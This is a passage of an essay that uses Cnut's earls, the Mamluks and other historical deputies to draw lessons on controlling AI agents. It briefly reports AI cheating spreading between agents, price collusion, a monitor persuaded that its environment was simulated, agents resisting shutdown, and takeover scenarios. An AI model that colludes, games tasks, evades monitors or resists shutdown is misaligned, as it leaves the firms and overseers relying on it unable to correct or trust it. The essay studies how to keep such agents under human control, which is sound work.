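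Riedl and Desai expect existing payment checks to catch many of an agent's mistakes, because a bank can refuse or reverse a purchase. These checks help less when an agent makes a promise before any payment, for example by booking a restaurant table that nobody uses. They want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the restaurant can decide whether to accept the booking.

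Outsiders may also refuse to deal with an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead, because the agent is only exercising the person's existing right. American courts may take a different view. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the website.

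According to Kolt, agency law normally lets an agent appoint its own deputy only if the principal consents, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. Ulf could have pleaded a similar emergency when he had Harthacnut made king, since Cnut was overseas and an invasion was coming, though the forged letter would have weakened his case. An AI agent can often contact its principal within seconds, so it should rarely need that exception.

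### 1. Withhold powers that let a deputy sustain itself

Cnut's earls could not issue their own coins and had no general right to raise taxes, which probably made a long revolt harder to pay for. But the evidence that these limits kept the earls loyal is weak. Æthelred's ealdormen worked under much the same limits, and one of them, Eadric, still changed sides.

For an AI agent, the equivalent powers include holding money, renting computers, copying itself and issuing its own credentials. Kolt describes research into whether agents can do some of these things, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet or building more agents. An agent without these powers can run only while somebody else provides the computers.

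But some jobs require such powers. An agent that manages a firm's servers must be able to start new ones, so the firm can limit how many it starts but cannot withhold the power altogether.

A deputy can also gain support that the ruler did not grant. In 1052, a year after King Edward had seized his estates, Godwine found sailors and supplies along the south coast. A firm could likewise come to depend on an AI agent that has no money or computers of its own, if the employees who used to do the agent's work have left.

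### 2. Keep a second line of report

Churchmen such as Archbishop Lyfing could complain to Cnut in person, though we know little about whether he heard of misconduct by earls.

A firm can let employees, customers and suppliers complain without going through the agent. It can also compare the agent's reports with records the agent does not control, such as delivery records. Other AI agents are less dependable inspectors. Kolt points out that they have the same kinds of weaknesses as the agents they watch, and that people who trust them may delegate even more. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that its environment was simulated.

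A firm also cannot rely on sub-agents to report a bad instruction. Tomašev and colleagues compare them to junior staff who hesitate to challenge a much more senior colleague. An agent trained to be agreeable and follow instructions may be just as reluctant to object.

A second line of report can also gain power of its own. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, gives an example from Tang China. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors bypassed the civil service and used eunuchs from the inner court to get orders to their commanders faster. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and therefore which problems he treated as urgent. Niu thinks that AI systems that search, rank and summarize documents could gain similar influence over officials who still sign every decision.

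Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu attributes this to governments dealing with failures internally before the public hears of them. But they may simply have fewer failures, and it is hard to tell which from a count of public reports. Managers can reduce the danger by regularly reading a random sample of the original records as well as the summaries.

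### 3. Make sure removal can be carried out

Edward's trouble with Godwine is the best English evidence for this lesson, since the king could exile him but could not keep him out.

A firm that revokes an agent's token may similarly find that some of the agent's orders still go through elsewhere. The firm may also hesitate to stop the agent, because, as Kolt warns, stopping an agent can be very disruptive when a lot depends on it. If an agent orders a hospital's supplies and nobody else knows how, the managers may keep it running even after they stop trusting it. Harthacnut may have kept Godwine for a similar reason. The hospital could prepare by having its staff place the orders themselves for one day every few months.

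Threatening to remove a deputy can provoke the revolt that the ruler fears. If Stenton was right about the fleet of 1022, this is what happened with Thorkell. The risk should be smaller with an agent that does not value its position, but an agent trained to finish its tasks might treat a shutdown as an obstacle. The firm therefore needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. It also needs a plan for unfinished work, because a sudden stop could leave a supplier unpaid or a database half updated.

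### 4. Let grants expire before power accumulates

Cnut is not known to have set a fixed term for any earl. The argument for fixed terms comes from the next generation, when Edward could not keep Godwine's family out of office. We cannot tell whether they would have prevented this or just given earls a reason to rebel sooner.

AI agents accumulate other things, such as stored notes, permissions meant to be temporary, and systems that depend on them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an agent keeps learning after it receives authority, so an agent that a firm tested in January may behave differently by June. An expiry date gives the firm a reason to test it again.

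Replacing the agent can also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, cheating was less likely to carry over to a new problem when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes.

Myerson objected that governors who were moved regularly would care less about a province's future. This matters less for an AI agent, which may have no personal stake in the future. The practical difficulty is the number of renewals. If a manufacturer with 160 agents renewed every grant weekly, its staff would have to decide on more than 8,000 renewals a year, and would probably start approving them without checking. Longer terms for low-risk work would leave staff more time to examine the rest.

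### 5. Settle who inherits control when the principal changes

When Cnut died, Leofric supported Harold Harefoot, and Godwine supported Harthacnut, who was overseas. Each earl could say that he was serving Cnut's heir.

An AI agent's principal can change when a manager leaves or a company is sold. Under agency law, an agent can lose its authority once it should realize that the principal would no longer agree to its actions. But an AI agent may have no way to know that the principal would object. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares forgotten agents to abandoned satellites.

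An agent may also obey an impostor. Cheong and colleagues cite a test in which someone gained administrator access just by using a false display name.

A firm can name a successor in advance and set its agents to stop if nobody confirms the change. But the successor must also be able to act, and naming Harthacnut would not have brought him to England.

An efficient handover also makes it easier for the wrong person to seize power. Harold needed about two years to win over most of England's leaders, but someone who gained control of a single account might command all forty purchasing agents at once. Requiring two people to approve the transfer would reduce this risk.

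### 6. Do not count on rivalry between deputies

Rivalry between earls sometimes helped English kings. Leofric and Siward supported Edward against Godwine in 1051. But the next year the royal army did not want to fight, and in 1065 Leofric's grandson Edwin joined the rebels.

AI agents may be even less reliable than earls as checks on each other. Two copies of the same model don't compete for shires as earls did, and they tend to miss the same things. Suppose two AI checkers each miss one bad order in ten. If their weaknesses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model, together they may still miss one in ten.

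Agents can also help one another against the people they serve. Kolt notes that AI agents working for competing shops may learn to collude on prices. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread from one agent to others on the same team.

A mixture of models can still provide a useful check. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never cheated in those experiments, even when other agents did. Leofric and Siward were also useful to Edward, but he needed other protection for when rival earls would not fight or changed sides.

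### The Mamluk comparison

Cnut came to rely on men who owed him almost everything. The Mamluks of Egypt, slave-soldiers who seized power in 1250, are a warning about that approach. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* describes how Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, cut them off from their origins, trained them for ten to fifteen years, and then freed them and gave them land. The Mamluks could not found dynasties, because their sons were not allowed to become Mamluks and their land went back to the state when they died.

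Sultan al-Salih bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them together on an island in the Nile. As soldiers they defeated a crusade for him, but he died during the campaign. When his son Turanshah threatened to purge their commanders, the soldiers killed him. Mamluks went on to rule Egypt and Syria for 267 years, and eventually gained complete control over how new Mamluks were bought and trained.

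The essay concludes that an AI agent's initial loyalty does not guarantee that it will stay loyal. The Mamluk case also bears on several lessons from Cnut's reign. It supports settling the succession in advance, because the soldiers turned on the new ruler soon after the old one died. Their later control of training shows how powers that let deputies sustain themselves can keep them in charge, though it does not explain how the soldiers took over. The case weakens the argument for expiry, because the soldiers seized the state even though Mamluk land grants had a definite end.

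One reader replied to the essay that the Mamluks needed a thriving society, whereas AI systems might not need people at all. If so, the essay's observation that Cairo flourished under the Mamluks gives little reassurance about AI. The essay supports this observation with praise from the historian Ibn Khaldun, who was not a neutral witness because he held office under Mamluk sultans.

The comparison also depends on motives. Turanshah's killers feared for their lives, and we cannot assume that an AI agent would feel the same. The essay is partly a joke, and it includes a footnote warning against the conclusion that using AI agents is like owning slave-soldiers.

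### Does economics show that capable agents are dangerous?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, some of them gain influence, and many eventually fail together. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objected that research on principals and agents had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal.

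Economic models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet these agents typically gain only modest "agency rents", the extra rewards an agent can get because the principal cannot see everything. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered Hanson with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, ruled for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in settings where strong institutions punish serious abuse. Hanson's argument therefore works only if institutions or rivals can also restrain powerful AI agents.

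In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report that after a long search they found only two papers in which the principal was less able to reason than the agent. Most models also assumed that the principal knew every action open to the agent and that a court would enforce their contract. Because such models rule out surprises from the start, they cannot show that a dangerous one is unlikely.

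Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. New economic models could still help estimate how much AI agents might gain for themselves. An economist might replace the wage in such a model with computing power, which an agent needs to run. Carlier and Davidson also suggested studying kings killed by their own guards, as a closer parallel to many AI risks.

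Hanson replied that people can criticize any theory for its assumptions, and that anyone who thinks AI is a special case should build the models that show it. Some researchers are now applying the theory to AI directly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined some of the deceptive behaviour that AI researchers have recently given new names.

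Cnut's reign fits Armstrong's emphasis on circumstances, since Godwine stayed loyal while the Norwegian chiefs, who had another king to turn to, did not. But two kingdoms are too few to show how much a deputy's ability matters.

### How one case can mislead

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a list of deposed child kings is a biased sample. If advisers overthrew 30 of every 100 child kings and 30 of every 100 adult kings, a list of the 30 children would look alarming even though children were in no more danger than adults. To measure the risk, a historian would also have to count the kings who kept their thrones. Another reader thought the average was the wrong measure, because Christiano was worried that even one powerful AI system might turn dangerous.

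Different cases can also lead to opposite advice:

| Case | What happened | Advice it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Cnut's English earls after 1023 | Most stayed loyal while he lived | Choose deputies who owe you everything |
| The Mamluks | They owed the sultan everything, then killed his heir | Do not let such deputies control your army |
| Tang messengers | They came to control what the emperor read | Watch the people who bring you information |
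| Edward V's protector | He took the throne himself | Do not give one guardian all the power |

Cnut is also a selected case, attractive as an example because his earls have a reputation for loyalty. Someone who began with a king whose deputies overthrew him would have drawn different lessons. With so many rulers to choose from, a writer can find a precedent for almost any view of AI.

Even if we studied a fair sample of rulers, we might not find one rule that suits every AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organizing work is best in all conditions. An agent that drafts emails and one that manages a hospital's supply orders may need quite different controls.

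History is useful here mainly as a source of ideas to test, because we cannot rerun Cnut's reign with and without rival earls and compare the results. A firm can give the same task to many copies of an agent, some with an independent inspector and some without, and count how often each group oversteps its authority.
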